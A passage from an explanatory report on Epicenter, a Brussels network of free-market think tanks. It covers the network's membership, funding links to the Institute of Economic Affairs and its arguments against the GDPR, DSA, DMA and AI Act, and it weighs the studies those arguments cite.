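# Epicenter: the Brussels network of free-market think tanks and its case against EU digital and AI rules

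## What Epicenter is, who belongs to it and who pays for it

Epicenter, the European Policy Information Center, is a Brussels network of national think tanks that favour free markets. It has published on EU economic policy since 2014, and its home page lists its subjects as the digital economy, trade, energy, finance, welfare and public health. Its main recent texts on technology are the report *Digital Revival?* (February 2025) and the briefing *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (July 2025). Both criticise the EU's digital rules and mostly recommend narrowing, pausing or reviewing them rather than repealing them.

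This report refers throughout to four EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 sets out online platforms' duties to their users and what they must do about illegal content. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, sets special rules for the largest platforms, known as gatekeepers. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for those who make or use artificial intelligence, which vary with the risk of the use or the model.

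### Six founders, twelve members

Six think tanks launched Epicenter on 14 October 2014 at a conference in the European Parliament: the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA, United Kingdom), Timbro (Sweden), Istituto Bruno Leoni (Italy), Institut économique Molinari (France), the Lithuanian Free Market Institute and Civismo (Spain). The programme covered topics from global trade to "fostering a digital sector in the EU". In *IEA launches new European policy initiative* (2014), the IEA said it was starting the network "alongside five other prominent think tanks". The Lithuanian Free Market Institute's *New European policy network EPICENTER is launched in Brussels* (2014) has almost the same text and also presents the IEA as the leader. An article in Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, traces the network's origins to the Stockholm Network, a defunct think-tank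 alliance.

CEPOS from Denmark and FOR from Poland joined in 2017, and KEFiM from Greece became the ninth member in July 2018, according to Tobacco Tactics' *EPICENTER*, a profile by University of Bath researchers who track the tobacco industry. Two more organisations then joined and Civismo dropped off the list, bringing the total to ten. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) records two further arrivals in the twelve months to March 2025, for a total of twelve. It does not name them, but only the Bulgarian and Spanish members below appear in Epicenter's newer lists and not in its older ones.

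| Country | Member think tank | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Institute of Economic Affairs | 2014 |
| Sweden | Timbro | 2014 |
| Italy | Istituto Bruno Leoni | 2014 |
| France | Institut économique Molinari | 2014 |
| Lithuania | Lithuanian Free Market Institute | 2014 |
| Denmark | CEPOS (Center for Political Studies) | 2017 |
| Poland | FOR (Civil Development Forum) | 2017 |
| Greece | KEFiM (Centre for Liberal Studies) | July 2018 |
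| Germany | Prometheus | after July 2018, by March 2024 |
| Slovakia | INESS (Institute of Economic and Social Studies) | after July 2018, by March 2024 |
| Bulgaria | Institute for Market Economics | year to March 2025 |
| Spain | Fundalib (Foundation for the Advancement of Freedom) | year to March 2025 |

Epicenter's website is inconsistent about the number of members. The main text of *Member Think Tanks* gives twelve members from twelve countries, but the country list further down the page places thirteen national bodies among the members, because it adds a second Polish one, the Warsaw Enterprise Institute. The same list and Epicenter's *Who we are* both describe Epicenter as an initiative of ten think tanks, a figure that almost certainly dates from before the last two members joined. Twelve is the better figure, because a paper that Epicenter published in June 2026 names twelve members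 and leaves out the Warsaw institute. The institute is either a recent addition or a partner listed in the wrong place.

Partners collaborate with Epicenter more loosely, and its website lists fifteen of them in fourteen countries. They include Avenir Suisse in Switzerland, Libera in Finland, the Consumer Choice Center in Luxembourg and the Bendukidze Free Market Center in Ukraine. Several work outside the EU.

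### A small office and borrowed authors

Epicenter's Brussels team is small, with six people listed under *Key people* in February 2026: Adam Bartha as director, a head of outreach to the EU institutions, two project managers and two trainees. Research fellows and experts at the member think tanks do most of the writing. Epicenter's "publications" are long studies, which it describes as peer-reviewed. Its briefings are short papers for policymakers, and its blog runs shorter pieces, some by young authors.

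The network put out 39 publications, 6 briefings and 46 blog posts in the year to March 2025, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA). The IEA's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the year ended 31 March 2024* (2024) gives 15, 7 and 37 for the year before. The IEA also says the reports from the year to March 2025 were cited in 1,866 media outlets and reached an estimated 300 million Europeans. That estimate presumably adds up the outlets' audiences, because 300 million people, in an EU of about 450 million, cannot all have read something by Epicenter.

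The June 2026 paper shows how the network pools its experts. Its author, Michael von Prollius, is a Berlin economist who serves as an Epicenter expert on behalf of Prometheus, the German member. *EU Regulatory Observatory* (von Prollius, 2026) reports how twelve experts rated a proposed industrial law, the Industrial Accelerator Act, on a scale from 0 (complete regulation) to 10 (complete deregulation). The experts also rated imaginary policies so that the organisers could correct for differences in how people use the scale. The organisers then weighted the answers by each expert's stated confidence. The plain average was 4.75 and the weighted average was 4.52; von Prollius's own score was 3.

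The scale runs from "anti-liberal" at the bottom to "pro-liberal" at the top, so a score measures how far a law is from the panel's ideal. It does not estimate the law's effect on prices, investment or safety, though a reader who sees the number in a news story could easily think it does.

Epicenter also attaches a notice to its publications that the views are the author's and that neither the network nor its members have a "corporate view". "Epicenter's position" on a law is therefore shorthand for the arguments in the texts it chose to publish. The shorthand is fair when several texts agree, because the members share stated principles and Epicenter decides what to publish under its name. It is weaker when the only source for a claim is a single briefing.

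### The part of the Institute of Economic Affairs

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) has played a much larger role in Epicenter than its place as one of twelve members suggests. In its accounts to March 2024, the IEA wrote that it "conducts its European Outreach activities through Epicenter", and described Epicenter as an AISBL, the Belgian legal form for international non-profit associations, with senior IEA employees as its directors. Bartha's speaker biography at LibertyCon, written when the network had ten members, also lists him as the IEA's Director of International Outreach. One of his predecessors, Diego Zuluaga, was also the IEA's head of financial services and technology policy until 2018, according to Tobacco Tactics.

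The same accounts show that the IEA spent about £110,000 during the year from a fund of donations given specifically for Epicenter. It added £86,417 from its general funds and lent the network its director for five months, at an employment cost of £15,486. If those three items do not overlap, the total is roughly £212,000, or 7% of the IEA's spending that year. New donations to the Epicenter fund came to only £28,000, so most of the £110,000 came from a balance left from earlier years.

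In the accounts for the following year, the Institute of Economic Affairs calls Epicenter its "former European outreach initiative" and says it is now part of an organisation named IEA Forum, with the IEA remaining as the British member. The IEA renamed the Epicenter fund "International Projects", took in no new money for it and spent the remaining £26,106.

IEA Forum is legally separate from the charity but closely connected to it. Companies House's *Company Overview for IEA FORUM LTD (11825629)* lists its incorporation date as February 2019 and its registered office as 2 Lord North Street in Westminster, which is also the IEA's address. The company-data site Endole's *Iea Forum Ltd* page names three people with control over it, Linda Edwards, Robin Edwards and Bruno Prior. All three are IEA trustees, and Linda Edwards chairs the board. Bartha was a director of the company from November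 2025 to January 2026, and Epicenter's website still listed him as Epicenter's director the month after he left the company. Some office resources are evidently shared too, since the table of contents in von Prollius's paper contains a leftover link to a folder on the IEA's intranet, most likely because someone reused an IEA template.

The move made Epicenter's finances harder to trace, because the charity's accounts no longer state what Epicenter costs. IEA Forum had a turnover of about £815,000 in the year to March 2025, but that figure does not separate Epicenter from the company's other work. The payments that the IEA discloses are from the company to the charity, and came to £580,600 in donations and fees in 2023–24 and £120,400 the year after.

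### Public money, private donors

Epicenter states that it and its members accept no taxpayer funding. FOR made the same claim about the network's think tanks when it joined, in an announcement headed *EPICENTER*. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE INSTITUTE OF ECONOMIC AFFAIRS LIMITED* is consistent with the claim for the IEA, the member that did most to finance the network. It shows no income from government grants or contracts in any year from 2021 to 2025. This evidence does not cover the other eleven members, and it does not address critics' concerns, which are about private funding.

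Organisations that try to influence EU law or policy enter themselves in a public database, the EU Transparency Register, according to its *Guidelines*. Epicenter registered in May 2016, about a year and a half after its launch. LobbyFacts' *European Policy Information Center (EPICENTER)*, which republishes the register's data, shows declared lobbying costs of €100,000 to €199,999 for 2020, two lobbyists equivalent to 1.25 full-time posts, and no meetings with the European Commission. LobbyFacts warns that the costs look unusually high and that Epicenter may have over-declared them. It also notes that think tanks have not had to declare their lobbying spending since September 2021, which is probably why there is no later figure to compare.

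Epicenter's fullest statement about its donors dates from January 2018, when it declared in the register that the IEA had funded it entirely in the 2016 financial year. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, had complained repeatedly that Epicenter did not disclose where its money came from. The group's *Thinking allowed?* (2016) argued more broadly that think-tank status has become "a convenient vehicle for corporate lobbying activities". Tobacco Tactics treats Epicenter's declaration as an overdue admission. The declaration formally answered the complaint by naming a funder, but the IEA is itself a charity that relies on donations, and its accounts to March 2024 mention gifts "to support Epicenter" without naming any donor.

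The register's design makes this kind of partial answer easy. The European Court of Auditors found that registrants choose their own category, which determines the financial details they must give. Organisations with outside funders can therefore avoid naming them by declaring that they represent their own interests or those of their members. The auditors were describing the register as a whole, not Epicenter in particular.

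Epicenter's best-documented corporate link is to the tobacco industry. Philip Morris International declared in its register entry of April 2017 that it was a member of Epicenter. The industry watchdog STOP's *EPICENTER (the European Policy Information Center)* profile dates the listing to 2018 and reports that the company has since removed it. Epicenter's membership lists contain only think tanks. A declared membership does not prove that the company paid Epicenter, and Epicenter's statement about its funding covered 2016, so the two declarations can both be true. The nature of the company's membership remains unexplained.

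Donations to individual members are separate from Epicenter's own funding. Philip Morris International paid the Lithuanian Free Market Institute in 2017 for research on illegal trade in the Baltic states and Poland, and tobacco companies have also given money to the IEA, according to Tobacco Tactics. The Lithuanian grant is not evidence about Epicenter's budget. The distinction is less clear for the IEA, because in a year when it paid for everything, its donors were indirectly Epicenter's donors too. Tobacco funding is still far more relevant to the network's Nanny State Index, which ranks national rules on food, drink, smoking and vaping, than to anything Epicenter has written about data or platforms.

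The Charity Commission (2025), which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a compliance case on the IEA in May 2025 and had concluded it by November. The case looked at perceptions that the IEA was politically biased, lacked transparency about its funding and had predetermined policy positions. Opening such a case is not a finding of wrongdoing, and this one concerned the IEA's trustees, not Epicenter.

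Epicenter has published little in direct reply to its critics beyond its register entry. The nearest thing to a general defence is the policy in the accounts of the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA). The IEA says it accepts no commissioned research or government money, gives donors no editorial control, and "respects donor privacy" while encouraging donors to be open about their support. These rules, if the IEA keeps to them, address the crudest worry, that a company could order a conclusion. They do less to limit donors' influence over which subjects are studied, and outsiders cannot check for a pattern between gifts and topics without the donors' names.

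### The briefing with the Google footnote

In 2021, while the DSA was still a proposal, Epicenter published *The Digital Services Act and Small and Medium Enterprises* by Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey. The paper examines what the law would mean for small firms that use online platforms. In a footnote, Barczentewicz states that Google supported his work related to the report and that the views are his own and not Google's. He also thanks several organisations for comments, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies.

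The footnote does not state the amount or terms of the support. It also does not indicate that Google paid Epicenter, so it is evidence about one author's funding and cannot replace the network's missing donor list. It does show that Epicenter was willing to publish work by a Google-supported author on a law that would bind Google, and to disclose that support on the first page. The disclosure counts in Epicenter's favour, but the choice of author still gives readers reason for care.

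How much care a reader needs to take depends on the claim. Funding from an interested company can shape which questions an author takes up and which answers reach an audience, but it cannot make a sound argument false. Funding is also poor evidence that the company changed anyone's mind, since firms tend to support people who already agree with them, and Barczentewicz writes that he is drawing on his earlier work on the DSA. To show influence, a critic would need further evidence, such as a draft that changed after the money arrived.

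The briefing's arguments are unevenly supported. Barczentewicz warns that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid legal costs, and he cites academic studies, a joint statement by civil-society groups and a UN rapporteur. He also writes that platforms lack the motive to defend their users' interests, a criticism that covers Google, the briefing's sponsor. Google has a clear interest in his attack on the planned public databases of online advertisements, because it sells such advertisements and would have to publish the data. Barczentewicz calls the databases a "very grave, even existential, threat" to many small advertisers, but he offers no study, figure or example of a real firm to support this. That is reason to doubt the claim regardless of who funded the briefing.

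## The economic case against EU digital rules: GDPR, DSA and DMA

Epicenter's economic argument starts from fixed costs. A firm that has to hire a data protection officer or build a system for recording consent pays much the same whether it has ten thousand customers or ten million. A bill of €100,000 is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns €1 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns €1 billion. The large firm absorbs the cost, while the small one cuts back elsewhere, leaves the market or never enters it, and investors who expect this put their money into other countries. Large firms then face fewer rivals and gain market share, even where lawmakers wrote the rule to restrain them.

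Sánchez de la Cruz (2025), in *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, makes almost the same argument. He adds that the costs accumulate from law to law, and cites Mario Draghi's September 2024 report to the European Commission on EU competitiveness for a count of around 100 technology laws and over 270 regulators. His main example is the GDPR, and the argument fits that law much better than the other two. The DSA reserves its heaviest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, and the DMA binds only a handful of very large companies. The chapters on those two laws in Stagnaro and Năsulea's *Digital Revival?* (2025), a collection by authors from several member think tanks, rest mostly on other objections.

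### Data rules and small firms

Patryk Wachowiec of FOR, Epicenter's Polish member, wrote the GDPR chapter. He says the law requires firms to map their data, document what they do with it, carry out regular assessments and train their staff. He argues that small firms pay for this with money they could have spent on products, and that many end up complying on paper without protecting anyone's data better.

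He also objects to two of the law's principles. Data minimisation allows a firm to collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose, and purpose limitation restricts reuse of that data for other purposes. AI developers want large and varied datasets and often cannot foresee a system's eventual uses, so Wachowiec concludes that both principles put European developers behind American and Chinese ones. The trade-off is real, but the limits he criticises also provide much of the law's protection. Without purpose limitation, a patient who gave data to a clinic would have little say over its later use in advertising.

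His third complaint is uneven enforcement. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company active in several countries deals mainly with the data protection authority in the country where it has its main establishment. For several large technology firms, that is the Irish authority, which critics accuse of being slow and lenient. Germany has a separate authority in each of its sixteen states. Unlike courts elsewhere, Poland's supreme administrative court decided that vehicle registration plates do not contain personal data. A firm that sells across borders may therefore need separate legal advice in each country, which is another fixed cost.

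Wachowiec asks for lighter duties for small firms whose data processing carries little risk, standard templates, and a regulatory sandbox where firms can test a product under supervision before all the usual rules apply. He also wants the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, to oversee cross-border cases and issue binding decisions. This would give an EU body more power, which is an unusual request from a free-market network but a logical one if fragmentation is the problem.

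The chapter gives no figures for compliance costs, lost firms or lost investment. Epicenter's numbers come from the briefing by Sánchez de la Cruz, who draws on several academic studies.

### A third of the apps

Sánchez de la Cruz writes that the GDPR led to the removal of a third of the apps on Google Play and a 50% fall in new ones. He correctly reports the headline results of *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022). The study followed 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019, with quarterly checks on which apps had appeared and which had gone. Its exact estimate for the fall in new apps is 47.2%.

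In their model of the fixed-cost argument, a developer before the GDPR launches an app if its expected revenue *r* is greater than the development cost *C₀*. The law raises the cost to *C₁* and lowers revenue by *Δ*, so the developer now launches only if *r* − *Δ* > *C₁*. For an app already on sale, the developer knows the actual revenue, *ρ*, and has paid to build it, so the developer keeps it if *ρ* − *Δ* covers the cost of making it comply. The model therefore predicts that the apps that leave will be ones that few people use. But developers are bad at guessing which apps will succeed, so some of the apps that never appear would have been hits.

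The data fit both predictions. Exits jumped from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018, when the GDPR took effect, yet the apps that left around then had an average combined market share of only 3.3%. An abstract for a seminar on the same research, University of Cambridge's *GDPR and the lost generation of innovative apps*, says the exiting apps "had very little usage". Sánchez de la Cruz leaves this out, although it means that his most striking number matters least to consumers. The 40% fall in the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations matters more.

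It is harder to say whether the GDPR caused all this, because Janßen and colleagues had no control group. Either the law or something else affected apps almost everywhere, since 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the following year, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Kollnig and Binns (2022) offer another explanation in *Response*. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. The number of apps on Google Play dropped by 116,654 in a single day in late March, well before the GDPR applied. The number on Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

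Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and decided that the changes came too early or too late to explain the spike, but they did not discuss this particular clean-up. Their supporting evidence includes the finding that the departing apps had received fewer updates and had more often asked for access to sensitive data, but one would expect the same if Google were deleting neglected apps and those without a privacy policy.

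The fall in new apps is much better evidence against the GDPR than the loss of a third of apps. The fall was about as large on Apple's store, which Google's purge could not have affected, though a general slowdown in the app business would look much the same. In a survey of 650 German developers by the same team, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR probably did keep new apps off the market, but Epicenter should not attribute the loss of a third of apps to the law without mentioning Google's purge.

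The briefing also omits privacy. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the GDPR lowers consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%, or $28.74 per user a year. They compare this loss with the value of apps asking for fewer sensitive permissions, which they put at $1.13 to $11.25. The 32% figure assumes that developers cannot predict an app's success at all. When the team allowed for slight predictability, the loss fell to 17.5%, which would be roughly $16 per user and much closer to the upper estimate for privacy. They place little trust in their dollar figures, and permissions are only one part of what the GDPR protects. They also hesitate to judge the law "from our results alone", a caution the briefing leaves out.

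### Venture deals and market shares

The briefing's figure for investment is right, but its dates are wrong. Sánchez de la Cruz writes that European venture capital deals fell by 26% relative to the US "from 2016 to 2021". He cites *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, whose data end in 2019. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) explain in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* that they compared technology deals in the EU and the US from 2014 to 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. The number of monthly EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to the US after May 2018. The effects were larger in the first six months, and some of them lasted into 2019. The briefing therefore presents a result for about a year and a half as a five-year decline.

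Comparing the EU with the US filters out shocks that hit both, such as a worldwide slump in technology shares. The comparison is less reliable if investors move money between the two, because a deal that shifts from Berlin to Boston both lowers the EU figure and raises the US one. Jia and colleagues found a similar fall relative to other countries, which makes it less likely that a boom only in the US explains the result.

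A later paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), estimates that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%. For EU investors, the estimated fall was 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, which offset part of the loss. These results support Epicenter's argument that investors turn away, but mainly for foreign investors, who know European regulators less well.

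In their 2021 article, Jia and colleagues also compare data policy to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by having laxer rules than its neighbours, even if strict rules everywhere would leave all of them better off. On that view, a loss of investment to the US partly reflects American law, which would complicate the briefing's argument.

The last step, that incumbents gain share, is the least supported in the briefing. Sánchez de la Cruz writes that Google gained market share in online advertising while smaller companies struggled, but gives no source. His reference list includes a relevant paper by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg on the GDPR and concentration among companies that supply technology to websites. Janßen and colleagues cite an earlier version of it as evidence of rising concentration, but also report that the accompanying fall in websites' use of outside suppliers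 was temporary. Epicenter's argument depends on incumbents making a lasting gain, and Sánchez de la Cruz does not discuss how long the effect lasted.

### The DSA and lawful speech

Barczentewicz wrote two briefings on the DSA for Epicenter in 2021, when it was still a proposal, and the October one contains the Google footnote. The July briefing, *The New European Digital Services Act*, comes close to the fixed-cost argument. The draft law let users take disputes with a platform to an outside settlement body. The platform would pay the fees if it lost and would still bear its own costs if it won. Barczentewicz warned that a start-up with €50 million in turnover and no profit could go bankrupt while winning its cases. He rightly complained that the Commission had not tried to calculate this burden, but he did not estimate it either.

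His argument about speech is better. EU law shields a platform from liability for users' illegal posts until it learns of them. Under the draft, a sufficiently detailed complaint from anyone would count as knowledge. A large platform cannot investigate every complaint, so the safe choice is to delete the post, because it risks liability if it wrongly keeps a post but very little if it wrongly deletes one. Lawmakers partly met this objection in the final DSA, under which a complaint counts as knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

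*Digital Revival?* raises two versions of the same worry. Its introduction wrongly claims that the DSA deals with illegal content but "fails to define the concept". Article 3 defines it as information that does not comply with EU law or the law of a member state. This definition is broad, since it covers 27 national legal systems, and a moderator who has only a minute to decide will not always know what they prohibit.

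Piotr Oliński, also of FOR, is more careful in the DSA chapter. He fears that a broad reading of "illegal" would lead platforms to block too much, particularly because they must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. His evidence is mixed. He cites research suggesting that only a small part of the "hateful" content blocked on Facebook was illegal, but he also reports that under NetzDG, an earlier German law on removing unlawful posts, only a minority of complaints led to blocking in its first years.

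Oliński had little evidence of how the DSA works in practice. By late October 2024 there had been 58 investigations, most of them still at the stage of requests for information, and the EU's top court had not yet ruled on the law. His best example of political misuse is a letter that Thierry Breton, then a commissioner, published in August 2024. In it, Breton reminded Elon Musk of his duties under the DSA before Musk's broadcast conversation with Donald Trump. The protection of minors has dominated more recent enforcement, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), which counts 19 actions since May 2025. That makes the fear of political enforcement look less urgent, but it doesn't show whether platforms are over-blocking on their own initiative to stay out of trouble.

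Oliński recommends Commission guidance on illegal content, reference to human-rights case law, and a later review of whether the reporting duties are proportionate. He would also hand enforcement of the DSA and the DMA to an independent body, because the Commission is partly political.

### Two opposite complaints about the DMA

Giuseppe Colangelo, a law and economics professor at the University of Basilicata, argues that the DMA duplicates competition law. Under competition law, an authority must define a market, show that a company dominates it, prove harm to competition and consider any benefits. The DMA drops these steps, identifies gatekeepers mainly by size and gives them a fixed list of duties and prohibitions. Colangelo traces the list to earlier competition cases, almost all of which the authorities won, and concludes that competition law was already working.

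The usual reply is that competition cases take too long. Colangelo answers that critics keep citing one exceptional case, Google Shopping, which the Commission investigated for about seven years, while proceedings against digital platforms average about two. That average appears to leave out appeals, which took another seven years in Google Shopping. His history of the list supports the opposite conclusion equally well, because if authorities keep winning cases over the same conduct, a general ban saves them from proving it again each time.

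Colangelo's argument about the DMA's side effects is stronger. A company may face proceedings for the same conduct under both the DMA and competition law. Several countries have also given their own authorities new powers over digital platforms, which brings back the national differences the DMA was supposed to prevent. But Colangelo concedes that regulation is better equipped than competition law, "at least in theory", when the remedy is to make a platform work with rivals' products.

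By contrast, Oliński's chapter on the DMA, a few pages later, mostly criticizes the law for doing too little, though he considers it far too early to judge. He calls its obligations on mergers "extremely weak", because a gatekeeper that plans to buy another company only has to notify the Commission. If the DMA proves only marginally effective, he suggests separating related platform services, a remedy known as unbundling that regulators already use in the energy sector. The DMA already lets the Commission impose structural remedies, up to the sale of a business, but only on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules.

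The summary at the front lists both complaints in successive bullet points without choosing between them, so a reader cannot tell whether Epicenter thinks the DMA goes too far or not far enough. An edited collection may contain disagreement, and Epicenter disclaims any corporate view, but its later output leans towards Colangelo's position. Introducing a June 2025 paper on its *Digital Briefings* page, Epicenter warns that the DMA's "one-size-fits-all obligations" could freeze digital markets. Neither chapter claims that the DMA imposes costs on small firms. Oliński's merger and unbundling proposals would restrain the same incumbents that Epicenter says the GDPR has helped.

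### Finance comes first

The subtitle of *Digital Revival?* is "How regulation prevents the rise of European tech leaders", but its first chapter is mainly about pensions. Cécile Philippe, who heads the Institut économique Molinari, argues that Europe lacks the long-term savings that pay for risky innovation. Pension funds can hold shares for decades, but most large EU countries rely on pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners and little capital builds up. Banks and insurers financed the steady growth of Europe's smaller companies after the war, but they are poorly suited to funding breakthroughs.

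Philippe reports that the stock-market value of European companies was 70% of EU GDP at the end of 2020, compared with an average of 147% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A year later, pension funds held assets worth 34% of GDP in the EU, compared with an OECD average of 100%. In Germany, France, Italy and Spain, retirement savings were between 8% and 15%. She concludes that these financing issues "must be prioritised".

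The subtitle covers this only if read loosely. Philippe blames the shortage of savings partly on "ill-advised regulatory choices", and she mentions the capital rules that limit what banks and insurers can invest. But those are financial rules and pension policy, which repealing the GDPR would not change. The tension is clearer in the introduction to the collection, which presents weak finance as the long-run cause and regulation as something that made matters worse. The web page for Epicenter's *Digital Revival?* reverses that order, putting more capital for start-ups last in the list of demands, after simpler compliance and clearer guidelines.

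The timing supports Philippe's explanation. Sánchez de la Cruz himself notes that between 2000 and 2019 information and communication services contributed six times more to growth in value added in the US than in the EU. The GDPR applied for less than two of those years, and the DSA and DMA did not yet exist. He also points out that 40 of 147 "unicorns" (start-ups worth over $1 billion) founded in the EU moved abroad, mostly to the US, but founders seeking deeper capital markets would also have moved there.

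Meyers (2024), in *Implementing the AI Act*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, also considers the complexity of the EU's technology laws only one cause of weak investment in European technology, and "probably not the main reason", though he criticises the laws as inconsistent and overlapping. He adds that American firms are more likely than European ones to name business regulation as a barrier to investment. That comparison covers firms in general, and American firms may be quicker to complain, so it cannot settle the question for technology. Von Thun (2025), in *Europe's tech deregulation destined to backfire*, goes further and calls the idea that excessive regulation explains Europe's lack of tech giants "fundamentally flawed".

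Philippe's figures suggest a comparison that would test the two explanations, though *Digital Revival?* does not make it. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have retirement savings of between 109% and 229% of GDP, and they are subject to the same GDPR, DSA and DMA as Germany and Italy. If finance is the main constraint, their technology companies should do markedly better for their size.

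## What Epicenter says is wrong with the AI Act

Epicenter was late to address the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and the EU adopted it in spring 2024. Epicenter's list of digital briefings has no entries between a paper on the DSA in October 2021 and one on central bank digital currencies in October 2024. The list leaves out Epicenter's blog and its members' own publications, so shorter pieces on the AI Act may exist.

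Barczentewicz, who wrote Epicenter's 2021 briefings on the DSA, also wrote about the AI Act that year, but for the Center for Data Innovation. In *More Than Meets The AI*, Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued that the draft defined AI so broadly that it covered most software. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that the news site Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

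Diana Năsulea of the Institute for Economic Studies – Europe and William Hongsong Wang of Fundalib, Epicenter's Spanish member, wrote Epicenter's first long treatment of the Act, a chapter in Stagnaro and Năsulea's *Digital Revival?*. They call the Act "a bold step", praise its focus on trust and safety, and ask for refinements. The book came out six months after the Act entered into force, so the chapter could only affect how the EU applied or amended the law.

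### Does the Act define AI?

Năsulea and Wang say the Act lacks a proper definition of AI. They wanted an "intentional" definition (the usual term is "intensional"), which states the characteristics that make something AI. They say the EU instead produced an extensional one by sorting applications into risk levels, and that this shows the EU's "limited grasp of the technology at hand".

Article 3 of the Act contradicts them. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. European Liberal Forum's *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also identifies inference, autonomy and adaptability as the core elements. The risk levels determine which duties apply to a system that already meets the definition.

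The complaint would have been more accurate in 2021, when the Commission's draft covered software built with any technique on an attached list, including machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods. Barczentewicz and Mueller gave the example of a spreadsheet macro that checks whether a child lives in a school's catchment area. Because the macro follows logical rules and helps decide who gets a place, the draft would have classed it as high-risk, subject to the heaviest duties short of a ban. Those duties probably don't apply to it under the final Act, because a person wrote the rule, so the macro infers nothing, and because Article 6 exempts many systems that only carry out a narrow procedural task.

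The final definition is still open to interpretation, and the EDIH Network, which supports firms adopting digital technology, links to official guidelines on how to read it. Experts also disagreed about how the law should define AI. Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, wanted it to define AI by its applications, so that developers could not escape the law by choosing an obscure technique. Năsulea and Wang mistakenly attribute a similar approach to the final Act.

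Epicenter is right that the Act resembles product safety law, and Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* (2024) describes it the same way. Epicenter treats the resemblance as further evidence that the EU misunderstands AI. Haataja and Bryson, both computer scientists, wanted the law to go further and state explicitly that all software is a manufactured product. Treating AI as a product may be wrong, but the EU chose to do so deliberately and with expert support.

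### Electricity and general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many tasks. Năsulea and Wang argue that regulators can assess a spam filter, which does one thing, but can't foresee every use of ChatGPT, Llama or Gemini. They compare trying to regulate all these uses to America's Continental Congress trying to regulate all uses of electricity in the eighteenth century.

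The analogy would work as an argument against a law that required developers to assess every use in advance, but the Act doesn't require this. Its separate chapter on general-purpose models requires all providers to document their models, give information to firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool takes on the high-risk duties for that use. Modern electricity law similarly has separate rules for the grid and for appliances such as toasters.

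The objection is partly valid, because a provider has to judge foreseeable large-scale risks before it knows what millions of users will do with the model, and lawmakers wrote these rules in a hurry. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised lawmakers in 2023, two years after the original proposal.

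### How vague are "high-risk" and "systemic risk"?

The Act classes AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The second covers a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education and credit. A provider can avoid the second classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk. Năsulea and Wang have a point here, because "significant" is a matter of judgement. The Act gave the Commission until February 2026, a year after their chapter appeared, to publish guidelines with practical examples.

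Estimates of the category's size also varied widely in the debate over the draft. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Mueller told Tech Monitor that up to 35% of the European economy was exposed, a figure he reached by adding up whole sectors. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected that the draft covered only specific applications within those sectors, such as education systems that assess students or decide on admission. CEPS is right about the law, but Barczentewicz and Mueller could quote the statement in the Commission's own supporting study that the actual proportion "is unknown".

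Năsulea and Wang's own example is weaker. They worry that biometric identification will face the same rules in controlled settings as in public spaces. But the high-risk list covers remote identification, which works without people's active involvement. It excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a staff entrance that matches a face to a badge.

Article 3 defines "systemic risk" at length and fairly loosely, but the Act presumes that a model poses it if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The better objection is that the number of calculations may be the wrong measure. IEP Bocconi's *What does the EU AI Act mean for Research?* points out that researchers keep getting the same results from fewer calculations. The EU can move the threshold, but according to the article, this will become "a constant wild goose chase". Năsulea and Wang do not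 mention the threshold.

They turn instead to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished risk, which people attribute to their own decisions, from danger, which they attribute to someone else's. They use this distinction to argue that the EU's approach is paradoxical, because it tries to inspire trust in AI by stressing how much harm it could do. They also argue that the Act struggles to turn abstract risks to fundamental rights into concrete rules. This is a serious problem, since unfair treatment is harder to measure than a faulty brake, but they do not test the argument on any particular duty in the Act. *Truly Risk Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more directly that important provisions are not based on risk, and concludes that the Act contains the tools to fix them.

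### Fines, and traces of older drafts

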